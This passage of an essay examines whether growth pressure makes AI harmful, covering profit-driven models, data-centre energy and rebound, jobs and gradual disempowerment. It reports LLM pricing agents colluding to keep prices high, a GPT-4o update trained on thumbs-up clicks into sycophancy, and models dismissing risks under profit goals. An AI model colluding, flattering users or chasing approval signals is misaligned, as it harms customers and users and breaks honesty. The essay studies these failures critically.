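A deadline reduced compliance more than any other pressure, including an appeal to save money. When the prompt described the regulation without saying "requires", mentioned a small fine and added that the purchase was urgent, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Critics of growth often blame it for haste, though hospitals and armies also face deadlines.

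### Prices and collusion

Profit goals can also hurt customers by weakening competition. When several AI agents set prices for rival sellers, they often charge above competitive levels without being told to cooperate. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes this result for GPT-4 and reports that sellers in a simulated auction colluded much more when they could message each other.

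*Position* (2026), a paper on collusion between AI agents, simulated a market in which the price would be 1.473 under full competition and 1.925 if the sellers acted as a monopoly. Agents told simply to maximise profit charged 1.669 on average, a little over 40% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When the prompt also told them to avoid collusion, the average price rose to 1.900 and their profits fell, so the warning seems to have confused them more than it restrained them.

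Companies can make the problem worse unintentionally, just by looking for prompts that work better. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers refined the agents' prompts to raise profits, the agents kept prices high more steadily.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three ways to bring prices down. A warning in the prompt, which appealed to the agents' good behaviour, helped a little. Making the agents expect to pay damages, as under ordinary competition law, brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding another seller lowered them the most.

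These agents did harm by failing to compete, unlike El and Zou's models, which did harm by competing. The goals of profit and growth also conflict here, because high prices usually reduce sales, and a company that wanted to sell as much as possible would have a reason to charge less.

### OpenAI's flattering update

All of these experiments used simulated customers, companies or markets. One case from real use involves GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, encouraged their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

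OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

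Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI chose to trust the good numbers over the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

This is the problem of rewarding what is easy to measure, on a very large scale. It resembles El and Zou's experiment, but with real users instead of simulated ones. It is weaker evidence about the effects of seeking profit. User approval helps a company that sells subscriptions, but OpenAI does not say that revenue influenced the decision, and a charity that trained a chatbot on the same clicks could have made the same mistake.

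The company began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after finishing the release. It promised to test future models for flattery and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when users liked the model. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 fits that promise.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also examined the episode after The New York Times reported on people whose conversations with chatbots had sent them "spiraling".

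Demand for an agreeable chatbot continued. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The restored version did not include the April update, but the users' reaction suggests why a company might hesitate to make its models less pleasing.

The quick withdrawal supports the view that companies correct faults that embarrass them, but this fault was easy for users to see, and OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day. A model that advised fewer companies to alert their boards would attract much less attention.

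### From one model to a whole economy

Together, the experiments make it likely that commercial goals can push some AI systems towards dishonesty or carelessness. They do not show that the goal of growth is especially harmful, since "sound business judgment" had about the same effect as "maximise growth", and votes, orders and deadlines also did harm.

They also cannot test whether a growth-based economy makes AI more dangerous, because every comparison takes place inside the present economy. For example, So compared a model that had a profit goal with the same model without one, but the companies that built these models had already chosen their training data, safety work and release dates. If the pressure to grow had already made all the models less careful, it would have affected both sides of the comparison equally, and So would not have detected it.

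An economy also reacts to what AI systems do. Customers return faulty goods, courts award damages and regulators change the rules, all of which could make the harm smaller than in a simulation. Other reactions could make it larger. If a model that often alerts the board annoys the managers who pay for it, they may switch to one that doesn't, which would give developers a reason to build models that alert the board less. Over several years this could matter more than any instruction in a prompt, but an experiment that tests a fixed set of models on fixed documents cannot detect it.

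None of these experiments told a model to earn enough and then stop, which is what a company in a post-growth economy might want. Researchers could test this by repeating So's main experiment, at a cost of about $123, with an added instruction such as "keep yearly profit above $5 million; any profit beyond that has no value". If the models dismissed as many risks as they do when told to maximise profit, a more modest goal would not be enough to make them careful. Testing Apertus, the publicly built Swiss model, on the same documents would also be useful, although it is less capable than its commercial rivals and might do worse for that reason alone.

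## Energy, resources and the rebound effect

AI systems use electricity whatever goals their owners give them, and electricity use is much easier to measure than dishonesty or carelessness, so environmental harm is the part of the claim with the best data. However, the data cover the industry's own consumption much better than AI's effects on consumption in the rest of the economy.

### Electricity, emissions and water

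The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, is the main source of world figures on data centres' electricity use. According to its *Energy demand from AI*, data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, which was 1.5% of the world's electricity. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA gives 485 TWh for 2025 and expects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world total. These figures include email, video streaming and everything else that data centres do. Electricity use is growing faster in data centres that focus on AI, where it rose by 50% in 2025.

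Data centres' electricity demand grew by 17% in 2025, while world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Because data centres started from a small base, they accounted for only about a twelfth of the world increase. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more. In some countries, data centres use a much larger share of electricity than they do worldwide. E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* cites estimates of 6% for the United States and nearly 2% for the world.

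Generating electricity for data centres emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. This figure excludes backup generators and the manufacture of chips and servers. The IEA expects it to reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035. That is still small, but data centres are among the few sectors whose emissions the IEA expects to rise this decade.

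The companies building the most report faster growth. In 2025, Google's electricity use rose by 37%, its greenhouse gas emissions by 18% and its water consumption by 34%, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Microsoft's electricity use rose by 24% to 37 TWh, according to Changemakr's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*. S&P Global (2026) puts the rise in Microsoft's emissions at more than 26%, but about half of this came from purchased electricity, after Microsoft stopped buying certificates that had lowered its reported emissions.

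Google's accounts need similar care. Emissions from its own operations fell by 2%, while those from its supply chain, which makes the hardware, rose by 25%, as PPC Land reported. The carbon-free share of its energy went from 66% to 65%, according to ESG Dive. Since its total electricity use grew by 37%, its use of electricity that was not carbon-free must have grown by about 40%. Its operational emissions could still fall because accounting rules let a company count clean energy it buys under contract, even when gas plants supply its data centres.

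Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* estimates that the company's carbon footprint would have been five times larger without the measures it took. Even if that is correct, the footprint grew. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) proposes tests for claims like this, such as whether the company counts too little of its impact and whether it reinvests its savings in more computing. A claim that fails these tests may describe a real improvement in efficiency, but it does not show that total harm is falling.

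Google consumed 10.9 billion gallons of water in 2025, or about 0.04 cubic kilometres. That is about one part in 100,000 of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water that people withdraw each year, mostly for farming. But water shortages are local, so a share of the world total is a poor measure of Google's effect. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says the company's projects replenished 78% of the fresh water it consumed, which helps a town near a data centre only if the projects are in the same river basin.

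Haste is the clearest link between these figures and the argument about growth. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a supercomputer that Elon Musk's company xAI said it built in 122 days. It reportedly ran mainly on gas turbines, many apparently without full permits, and polluted the local air. Other American developers plan to burn gas on site because connecting to the grid takes too long. A developer with more time could wait for a connection, though a government in an arms race would probably be in as much of a hurry.

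### How efficiency can raise energy use

The energy that a given AI task needs has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, according to the IEA. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Total consumption keeps rising anyway, and critics often put this down to the rebound effect, which is the part of an efficiency saving that people cancel by using more. Economists measure it as

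rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

Suppose an AI service uses 100 units of energy a year, and its engineers halve the energy needed for each task. If use stayed the same, consumption would fall to 50, so the expected saving is 50. But because each task is now cheaper, use rises to 2.5 times its previous level. Consumption becomes 2.5 × 50 = 125, 25% more than before. The actual saving is −25, and the rebound is 1 − (−25/50) = 1.5, or 150%. If use had only doubled, the rebound would have been 100%.

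A rebound above 100% is known as Jevons' paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that steam engines were using coal more efficiently while Britain burned more of it.

This calculation assumes that the efficiency gain caused the whole increase in use. Suppose instead that use would have doubled anyway because the model had become better at its job. Measured electricity consumption still rises from 100 to 125, but without the gain it would have reached 200. With the gain and no further increase in use, it would have been 100. The gain therefore saved 75 units out of an expected 100, so the rebound is only 25%.

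The size of the rebound also depends on what engineers improve. Electricity is a modest part of the cost of AI compared with chips and buildings. If it is a tenth of the cost, a chip that halves the energy per task lowers the price by only 5%. Customers who would use the service 2.5 times as much at half the price would then use it about 7% more, for a rebound of about 7%. A better algorithm that halves the computing per task saves chip time as well as electricity, so it could halve the price and produce the full 150% rebound.

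### What researchers have measured

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that both sides of the environmental debate about AI focus too much on direct effects, such as the electricity data centres use. They want researchers to study how AI changes behaviour as well. For example, a delivery company might use AI to save fuel on each trip, but faster deliveries could encourage so many extra orders that its vans drive further in total. People might also use the money or time AI saves them to fly, or replace a working phone to get AI features.

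As evidence of rebound within the AI industry, Luccioni and colleagues point out that chips and data centres have become more efficient while sales and energy use have risen. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023. Efficiency did not stop consumption from growing, but this evidence does not show how much of the growth efficiency caused. The researchers acknowledge that Jevons' paradox can oversimplify such causes. They also note that predictions of soaring energy use during the dot-com boom turned out to be wrong.

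Evidence on wider effects is thin and mixed. Google found that its navigation software reduced drivers' emissions by 3.4% on average, while a study of automation in homes and workplaces concluded that it increases resource use overall. Some of the largest effects may not appear in any company's accounts. Luccioni and colleagues describe a deal in which Microsoft's AI was to help Exxon Mobil produce 50,000 more barrels of oil a day. A group of Microsoft employees estimated that this could add more than six times as much carbon as Microsoft aimed to remove that year, but the company did not count it.

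Wiesner and colleagues make a more specific argument about reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centres grew by 550%, but their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Efficiency kept up with demand because demand eventually levelled off, as there is a limit to how much video people can watch. Demand for reasoning models may have no such limit, since more computing keeps producing better answers. Wiesner and colleagues expect that even if hardware became ten times as efficient and software a thousand times, developers would probably put the gains into deeper reasoning and wider use.

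They do not measure how demand responds to price, so this is a prediction about rebound, but events so far fit it. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI data centres used 50% more electricity, they did about fifteen times as much work. Major providers reported three times as many active users, so each user would account for about five times as much work. The IEA attributes this to people taking up reasoning, video and agentic tasks, which can need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

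Demand for AI reasoning still has limits, because somebody has to pay for each extra step and a slightly better answer is often not worth much. "Virtually unbounded demand", as Wiesner and colleagues put it, is therefore too strong. Supply is limited too, and the IEA expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

### Whether output can grow while harm falls

O'Neill and colleagues are concerned about the size of the whole economy as well as data centres. They argue that if AI led to explosive growth, the extra production would probably far outweigh any improvement in efficiency. Whether it would depends on how far growth can be decoupled from resource use and emissions. Decoupling is relative when resource use or emissions grow more slowly than output, and absolute when they fall while output grows.

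Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies in *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling*. They found that relative decoupling was common but absolute decoupling was rare, and concluded that decoupling at the observed rates could not deliver the rapid cuts that climate targets require.

Later evidence on emissions is more encouraging. Vogel and Hickel (2023), critics of growth, found in *Is green growth happening?* that 11 of 36 rich countries cut their CO2 emissions between 2013 and 2019 while their economies grew, even counting the emissions from making their imports. At those rates, however, these countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. World emissions might have peaked in 2025, according to the IEA's latest yearly outlook, which Evans (2026) describes in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*.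 If so, the world as a whole may be starting to cut emissions while its economy grows, as only some countries had done before. But the same outlook still projects at least 2.4°C of warming.

Economic growth is harder to decouple from material use than from emissions. CO2 is a by-product, so a wind farm can replace a coal plant and supply the same electricity without emitting it, but a building is made of its steel and concrete. Recycling cannot supply all the material for a growing stock of buildings and machines, because the old stock contains less material than the new one needs. World extraction of materials has more than tripled since 1970. Luccioni and colleagues cite an estimate that AI hardware will add 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste by 2030. The world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022 and formally recycled only about 22% of it.

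Explosive growth would make decoupling far more difficult. If output grows at a yearly rate g, the environmental impact of each unit of output must fall every year by

1 − 1/(1 + g)

just to keep the total impact constant. The table also shows how fast it would have to fall to halve the total in ten years.

| Yearly growth | Output after ten years | Yearly fall in impact per unit, for a constant total | Yearly fall in impact per unit, to halve the total in ten years |
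|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 times | 0% | 6.7% |
| 3% | 1.3 times | 2.9% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 9.1% | 15.2% |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 23.1% | 28.2% |

CO2 emissions per unit of world output have fallen by roughly 2% a year in recent decades. The energy needed for each computation fell by about 20% a year between 2010 and 2018, according to figures from Wiesner and colleagues. If output grew by 30% a year, farms, steelworks and airlines would have to improve their efficiency faster than computing did in that period just to stop their total environmental impact from rising.

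An economy growing at 30% a year might not just produce more of the same things. Most of the extra output could be software or medical research, which need little material, and the AI driving this growth might also help build clean power stations very quickly. These are reasons to doubt that disaster is certain, but growth would have to be almost completely decoupled from environmental impact. After ten years, the impact per unit of output would need to have fallen by 93% just to keep the total at its starting level.

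The problem is much smaller if AI adds only modestly to growth, as many economists expect. The IEA estimates that this would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1% to 4%, because most of the extra growth would be in rich countries and knowledge-based services. In its analysis, energy policies and technologies make a much bigger difference than growth caused by AI. So people may disagree about the environmental danger of AI because they disagree about how fast it will make the economy grow.

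### Emissions that AI could avoid

AI can also save energy by finding methane leaks, adjusting heating in buildings, planning better routes and helping factories use less fuel. The IEA estimates that wide adoption of existing applications could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, four times the emissions it expects from data centres. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated": IEA report* (2025) puts this at about 5% of energy-related emissions, far less than climate targets require.

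The estimate describes what AI could do if people used it widely, and the IEA sees no momentum that would ensure such wide use. The IEA also says rebound effects could cancel the savings, for instance if self-driving cars drew passengers away from buses and trains. It later estimated that AI could save 3% of world energy consumption in 2035. But AI could also raise energy demand by 1% to 4% through economic growth, so the two effects might roughly cancel out.

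*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that 82% portrayed them as positive and only 8% as negative. However, 58% of the studies looked at particular applications, many of them designed to help the environment. Only 11% looked at systemic effects such as rebound, and fewer than 5% considered water.

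Studies of applications were the most optimistic, with 92% positive, compared with 69% of those on computing itself and 53% of those on systemic effects. With equal numbers of each type, about 71% would still be positive, so the choice of topics explains only part of the result. A bigger problem is that the review counts studies by their overall verdict, not by the size of the effects. Ten papers on efficient heating systems could all be right and still describe a smaller total effect than one paper on oil production. The searches also ended in December 2024, before much of the recent construction.

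### Caps, compute budgets and taxes

A resource cap sets a physical limit, such as the total electricity that data centres may use. A compute budget limits the amount of computing a person or organisation may do. Wiesner and colleagues recommend Pigouvian taxes, which are charges equal to the harm done, and caps, including compute budgets. O'Neill and colleagues adopt the same proposals. Resource caps and compute budgets affect rebound differently, as the earlier example shows. In each row of this table, engineers have halved the energy each task uses.

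| Policy | Use (before: 100) | Energy (before: 100) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 250 | 125 | 150% |
| Energy capped at 100 | 200 | 100 | 100% |
| Use capped at 100 | 100 | 50 | 0% |

A fixed energy cap stops consumption from rising, but developers can still use the whole efficiency gain for more computing. To reduce consumption, a government would have to lower the cap over time. A compute budget preserves the full energy saving from better efficiency, but it limits useful work even when the electricity is clean. Either policy could also push data centres into countries without such limits.

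A carbon tax works through prices. If the $10 billion data centre that costs $2 billion a year in interest and depreciation uses 2 TWh a year from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, it causes 800,000 tonnes of emissions a year. If each tonne does $100 of damage, a tax equal to the damage would be $80 million a year, or 4% of the interest and depreciation. The tax would have to be $2,500 a tonne to equal them. At $100 a tonne, the owner would have a good reason to buy cleaner power but little reason to do less computing. Wiesner and colleagues hope that taxes would leave resource-intensive AI viable only where its social value justified the damage, but a carbon tax of this size would do little to separate useful AI from trivial AI.

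None of these policies requires an end to growth. The European Union has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005, and those emissions have roughly halved while its economy has grown. A strict, falling cap on all materials would end growth if output cannot grow without more materials, even if that was not the aim. But a government could set such a cap without first settling the decoupling dispute, and accept whatever happens to GDP. This is close to what van den Bergh means by agrowth.

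The pursuit of growth may matter more to whether governments adopt such limits at all. Luccioni and colleagues describe how the Trump administration rolled back environmental protections in 2025 while promoting a $500 billion plan for AI data centres. A government that relies on AI for growth has a reason to keep electricity cheap and issue permits quickly. But Ireland and the Netherlands, whose governments also want growth, have stopped construction of new data centres in some regions as demand strained their grids.

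## Jobs, inequality and the loss of human influence

The rebound effect is bad for the climate but can be good for employment. Suppose a translator who uses AI finishes twice as many pages a day, and the price of a page halves. If customers then order 2.5 times as many pages, agencies need 25% more translators. If they order only 1.5 times as many, agencies need 25% fewer.

More productive workers can therefore mean more jobs or fewer, depending on how strongly demand responds, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). If AI makes each worker a times as productive and prices fall in proportion, employment changes by a factor of

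a^(ε − 1)

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Farming is the classic case of shrinking employment. Tractors made farmers far more productive, but people did not eat correspondingly more, and most farm jobs disappeared.

High demand protects translators' jobs only while translation still requires some human work. If AI does nine tenths of the work on every page, each translator can handle ten times as many pages, and enough new orders could keep them all employed. If AI does all the work, new orders create no jobs for translators.

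Who gains from growth depends on how income is divided between workers and owners of capital. In an economy that produces 100, workers might receive 60 and owners 40. If output doubles but the workers' share falls to 30%, workers still receive 60 and owners receive 140. If the workers' share falls to 20%, they receive 40, a third less than before. GDP doubles in both cases, so a government that judges its success by GDP could easily miss the difference.

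### Two forecasts

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add a total of 0.9% to 1.6% to American GDP over ten years. O'Neill and colleagues convert this into about 0.12 percentage points of extra growth a year. Such low estimates usually come from multiplying the share of work that AI can profitably take over by the average saving on that work. For example, if AI takes over 5% of the work and makes it 15% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.75%.

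In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's baseline scenario for AGI, machines become able to do all work within twenty years. Economic growth rises from about 2% to 18% a year, a rate at which output grows more than fivefold in a decade. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

The economy can grow without wages rising because employers value people for work that machines can't do. As fewer such tasks remain, more workers compete for them. Once machines can do everything, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work.

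The two forecasts differ mainly in what they assume AI will be able to do. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the low estimates are based only on the abilities of models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Models have improved greatly since then, so those estimates are out of date as forecasts for the next ten years. Korinek and Suh's scenario describes what would follow from full automation but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

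### Employment and pay in 2026

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. In the most AI-exposed fifth of jobs, it rose by about 4%. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, a shortfall that was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

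Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more as a helper. One possible reason the young suffer most is that AI is good at knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a beginner has to offer.

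Pay has changed much less than employment, but the figures cover only base pay, not bonuses or shares, according to the researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

It is unclear how much of this AI caused. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms.

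Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change this result.

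Both studies could be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a shop is not employed in the exposed occupation, but is not unemployed either. Evidence from France also points to a change in hiring before any general loss of jobs. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported in October 2026 that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

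These figures can't show whether Acemoglu's forecast or Korinek and Suh's is more accurate, because wages hold up in the early years of both. They do point to a possible externality. A company that trains fewer beginners saves money now, but every company in its field will later have fewer experienced people to hire. This could happen with or without economic growth.

### What exposure scores measure

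The American payroll study and O'Neill and colleagues' study of job satisfaction both sort occupations by exposure scores from a 2023 report by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. In that report, a task counts as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering the quality. An occupation's score reflects how many of its tasks are exposed.

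A score of 80% doesn't mean that a worker has an 80% chance of losing their job, because the score doesn't measure whether employers use AI, what AI costs them, whether customers will buy more, or whether the law requires a person to do the work. In the earlier example, all of the translators' tasks could be exposed, and agencies might still need 25% more translators.

O'Neill and colleagues compared old and new estimates of exposure to automation with how people feel about their jobs in 417 occupations. They measured those feelings by averaging the percentage of workers who were satisfied and the percentage who thought their work made the world a better place. The table shows the predicted average for an occupation with no exposure and one with complete exposure.

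| Automation estimates | Satisfaction and meaning with no exposure | With complete exposure | Variation between jobs that exposure explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 70% | 53% | 27% |
| 2023 | 60% | 64% | 1% |

In the 2013 estimates, the jobs that were easiest to automate were clearly less satisfying. The 2023 estimates show a slight link in the opposite direction, but it explains 1% of the variation, which is too little to matter much.

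Both comparisons use the same 2013 to 2015 survey of workers, so the study does not show that anyone's feelings about work have changed. The older estimates measure the probability that computers could take over an occupation, while the newer ones count tasks that AI could speed up. This difference may account for some of the change.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that AI now threatens jobs that give people meaning, such as teaching and therapy. This is possible, but the tasks exposed to AI may not be the ones people enjoy. A teacher might be glad to hand over the marking and spend more time with pupils.

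### How people could lose influence step by step

Work gives people bargaining power as well as pay and meaning. In January 2025, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues described what they call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system suddenly seizing control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, discusses the idea critically. The argument goes roughly like this:

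1. **Institutions serve people partly because they need them.** Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a culture needs people to carry it on, so ideas that leave their followers unable to support themselves tend to die out.
2. **Competition favours replacing people.** As AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more kinds of work, organisations that keep people in their roles fall behind those that don't. Leaders may replace people even if they would rather not.
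3. **Institutions then have less reason to look after people.** Workers can't stop a factory that runs without them. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies loses little revenue when its citizens are poor.
4. **Each loss makes the others worse.** Companies that no longer depend on workers can press governments for laws that favour automation. News and entertainment made by AI can persuade people that leaving decisions to machines is sensible. By the time people object, they may lack the power to change course.

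The process could begin well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, they could still outcompete people working without AI, and important work would gradually move away from what people care about.

Some oil-rich states resemble the third step, because they live on oil revenue and give their citizens little say. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes doesn't necessarily stop serving them.

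Competition alone could push organizations to replace people with AI. Even if the number of loans in a town never changed, a bank whose AI approves loans in seconds would take customers from a bank whose managers read every application. Rival armies in two stagnant economies would face similar pressure.

A government that needs growth to manage its debts has a reason to encourage automation and delay taxing it. It may also see no reason to intervene while GDP is rising.

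### Whether ownership, votes and law would protect people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, argues that people would remain in charge because they own capital. If wages disappeared, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. People with money would also still shape culture by choosing what to watch and read.

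The notes acknowledge that only a small fraction of people would have a large income from capital, but describe the concentration of power in a few people as a much more likely danger than the disempowerment of everyone. If researchers solve technical alignment, a handful of political leaders and company heads could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control and, if so, agree to prevent it. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

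This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence, including Pueyo's argument that owners would not escape. People who own almost nothing can take little comfort from it. For them, the difference matters mainly because they would have to restrain a few powerful people rather than a process that nobody controls.

Ownership is also less secure when nobody can earn a wage. Today, people who lose their savings can usually go back to work, but people who live on dividends in a fully automated economy can't. They depend entirely on the government to keep protecting their property, even though it no longer needs anything from them.

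The example of pensioners suggests that voting can protect people whose work is not needed. Few employers need pensioners, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and whose support the government still needs, and there has never been a country in which almost nobody's work mattered.

Formal power can also become empty. British monarchs still have to approve every law, but none has refused since 1708. This example only partly supports the idea that people could lose power quietly, since British kings lost much of theirs through civil war and revolution.

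AI might help people keep their influence if everyone had an assistant that faithfully represented them. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) argues that such assistants would be useful but not enough. At present, a person who sues a large company can sometimes outwit it, because both sides rely on human brains. If both relied on AI, the company could pay for a much more capable system. Its AI systems could also share all their information and work towards one goal, while personal assistants would serve millions of people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state that is committed to preserving their influence. That makes law and government essential, although AI might weaken them too.

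Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but no corrective resistance, such as people striking, protesting or voting for new laws in response to their own decline. Jedlička expects serious conflict, which could begin before very advanced AI arrives because people act on what they think is coming. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond.

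A smooth decline seems unlikely, but strikes work best while employers still need the strikers, so late resistance may achieve little. The payroll data suggest that resistance could come late because companies can hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, and the people who miss out may not know that AI was involved.

### Basic income, guaranteed jobs and shared ownership

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Under a job guarantee, the government promises paid work to anyone who wants it. O'Neill and colleagues propose both but worry that a basic income could create a "meaning vacuum". They would rather use the gains from AI to pay for work that markets undervalue, such as mental health support and restoring nature.

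Growth makes either policy easier to afford. Suppose a country produces $80,000 per person and pays everyone a basic income of $16,000, which takes 20% of its output. If AI raises output tenfold, the same payment takes 2%. In a country that automates just as much without growing, it would still take 20%. Degrowth would therefore require redistributing a much larger share of income to achieve the same result.

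A fixed payment could still leave people with little influence. In the economy that has grown tenfold, people who live on $16,000 would together account for 2% of spending, so companies would have little reason to produce what they want. If land became more expensive as the economy grew, they might also struggle to pay rent. A payment set at 20% of output would rise to $160,000 and avoid both problems, as long as the government kept paying it.

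Today, a basic income would give workers more bargaining power, because they could afford to turn down bad jobs. That advantage would disappear once employers no longer needed workers. Trials of basic income can't show what would happen then, since they take place in economies that still depend on human work.

A guaranteed job preserves a worker's influence only if others depend on the work. Nurses employed by the government can put pressure on it by striking, but people whose tasks a machine could do better cannot. The guarantee would therefore preserve the most influence in jobs that people want humans to do, such as looking after children. It could also make much of the population dependent on the government as a single employer, giving it a new kind of power over them.

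Wider ownership of capital could give people both income and influence. If a public fund owned a fifth of all capital, and capital earned 90% of all income, the fund would receive 18% of output, however large the economy became. Only voting shares, however, would also give people a say in how companies used AI.

Shared ownership has weaknesses too. If people can sell their shares, those who need money will sell, and ownership will become concentrated again. If a public fund holds the shares, its managers or politicians cast the votes. Public ownership of AI laboratories has the same problem. The income is not guaranteed either. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and in 2016 its governor cut the payment by about half.

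O'Neill and colleagues expect worker cooperatives to reduce job losses from automation. In a cooperative, the people whose jobs are at stake have a vote, and they would rarely vote to dismiss themselves. But they might well vote to stop hiring beginners, and the cooperative could still lose its customers to a cheaper, fully automated rival.

Basic income, guaranteed jobs and public funds depend on laws that a later government could repeal. People are more likely to win these protections, and to write them into constitutions, while employers and governments still need their work.

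## Whether economic growth lowers existential risk

Growth makes a basic income easier to afford, and it may do the same for safety. Some economists think slower growth would therefore put humanity in more danger. If they are right, the claim that growth makes AI more dangerous is false for existential catastrophe, the worst harm, even if it is true for electricity or jobs.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents the most developed version of this argument as a mathematical model. The model starts from the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. In the simplest version of the model, this rate depends only on how advanced technology is.

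### Less time in danger

Write A for the level of technology and δ(A) for the hazard rate at that level. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt

The chance that humanity survives is e^(−X). If X is 0.1, for example, it is about 90%.

The next step is to add up the same risk by level of technology instead of by year. Let v be the speed at which technology advances, in levels per year. Humanity needs dA/v years to cross a small stretch of technology dA, so it faces a risk of δ(A) × dA/v on the way. The sum over all stretches is

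X = ∫ (δ(A) / v) dA

Because v is in the denominator, doubling the speed halves the time humanity spends at each level, and so halves the cumulative risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that technology must pass through 100 levels before the world becomes safe, and that it normally advances by one level a year:

| Levels | Hazard rate per year | Risk at normal speed | Risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
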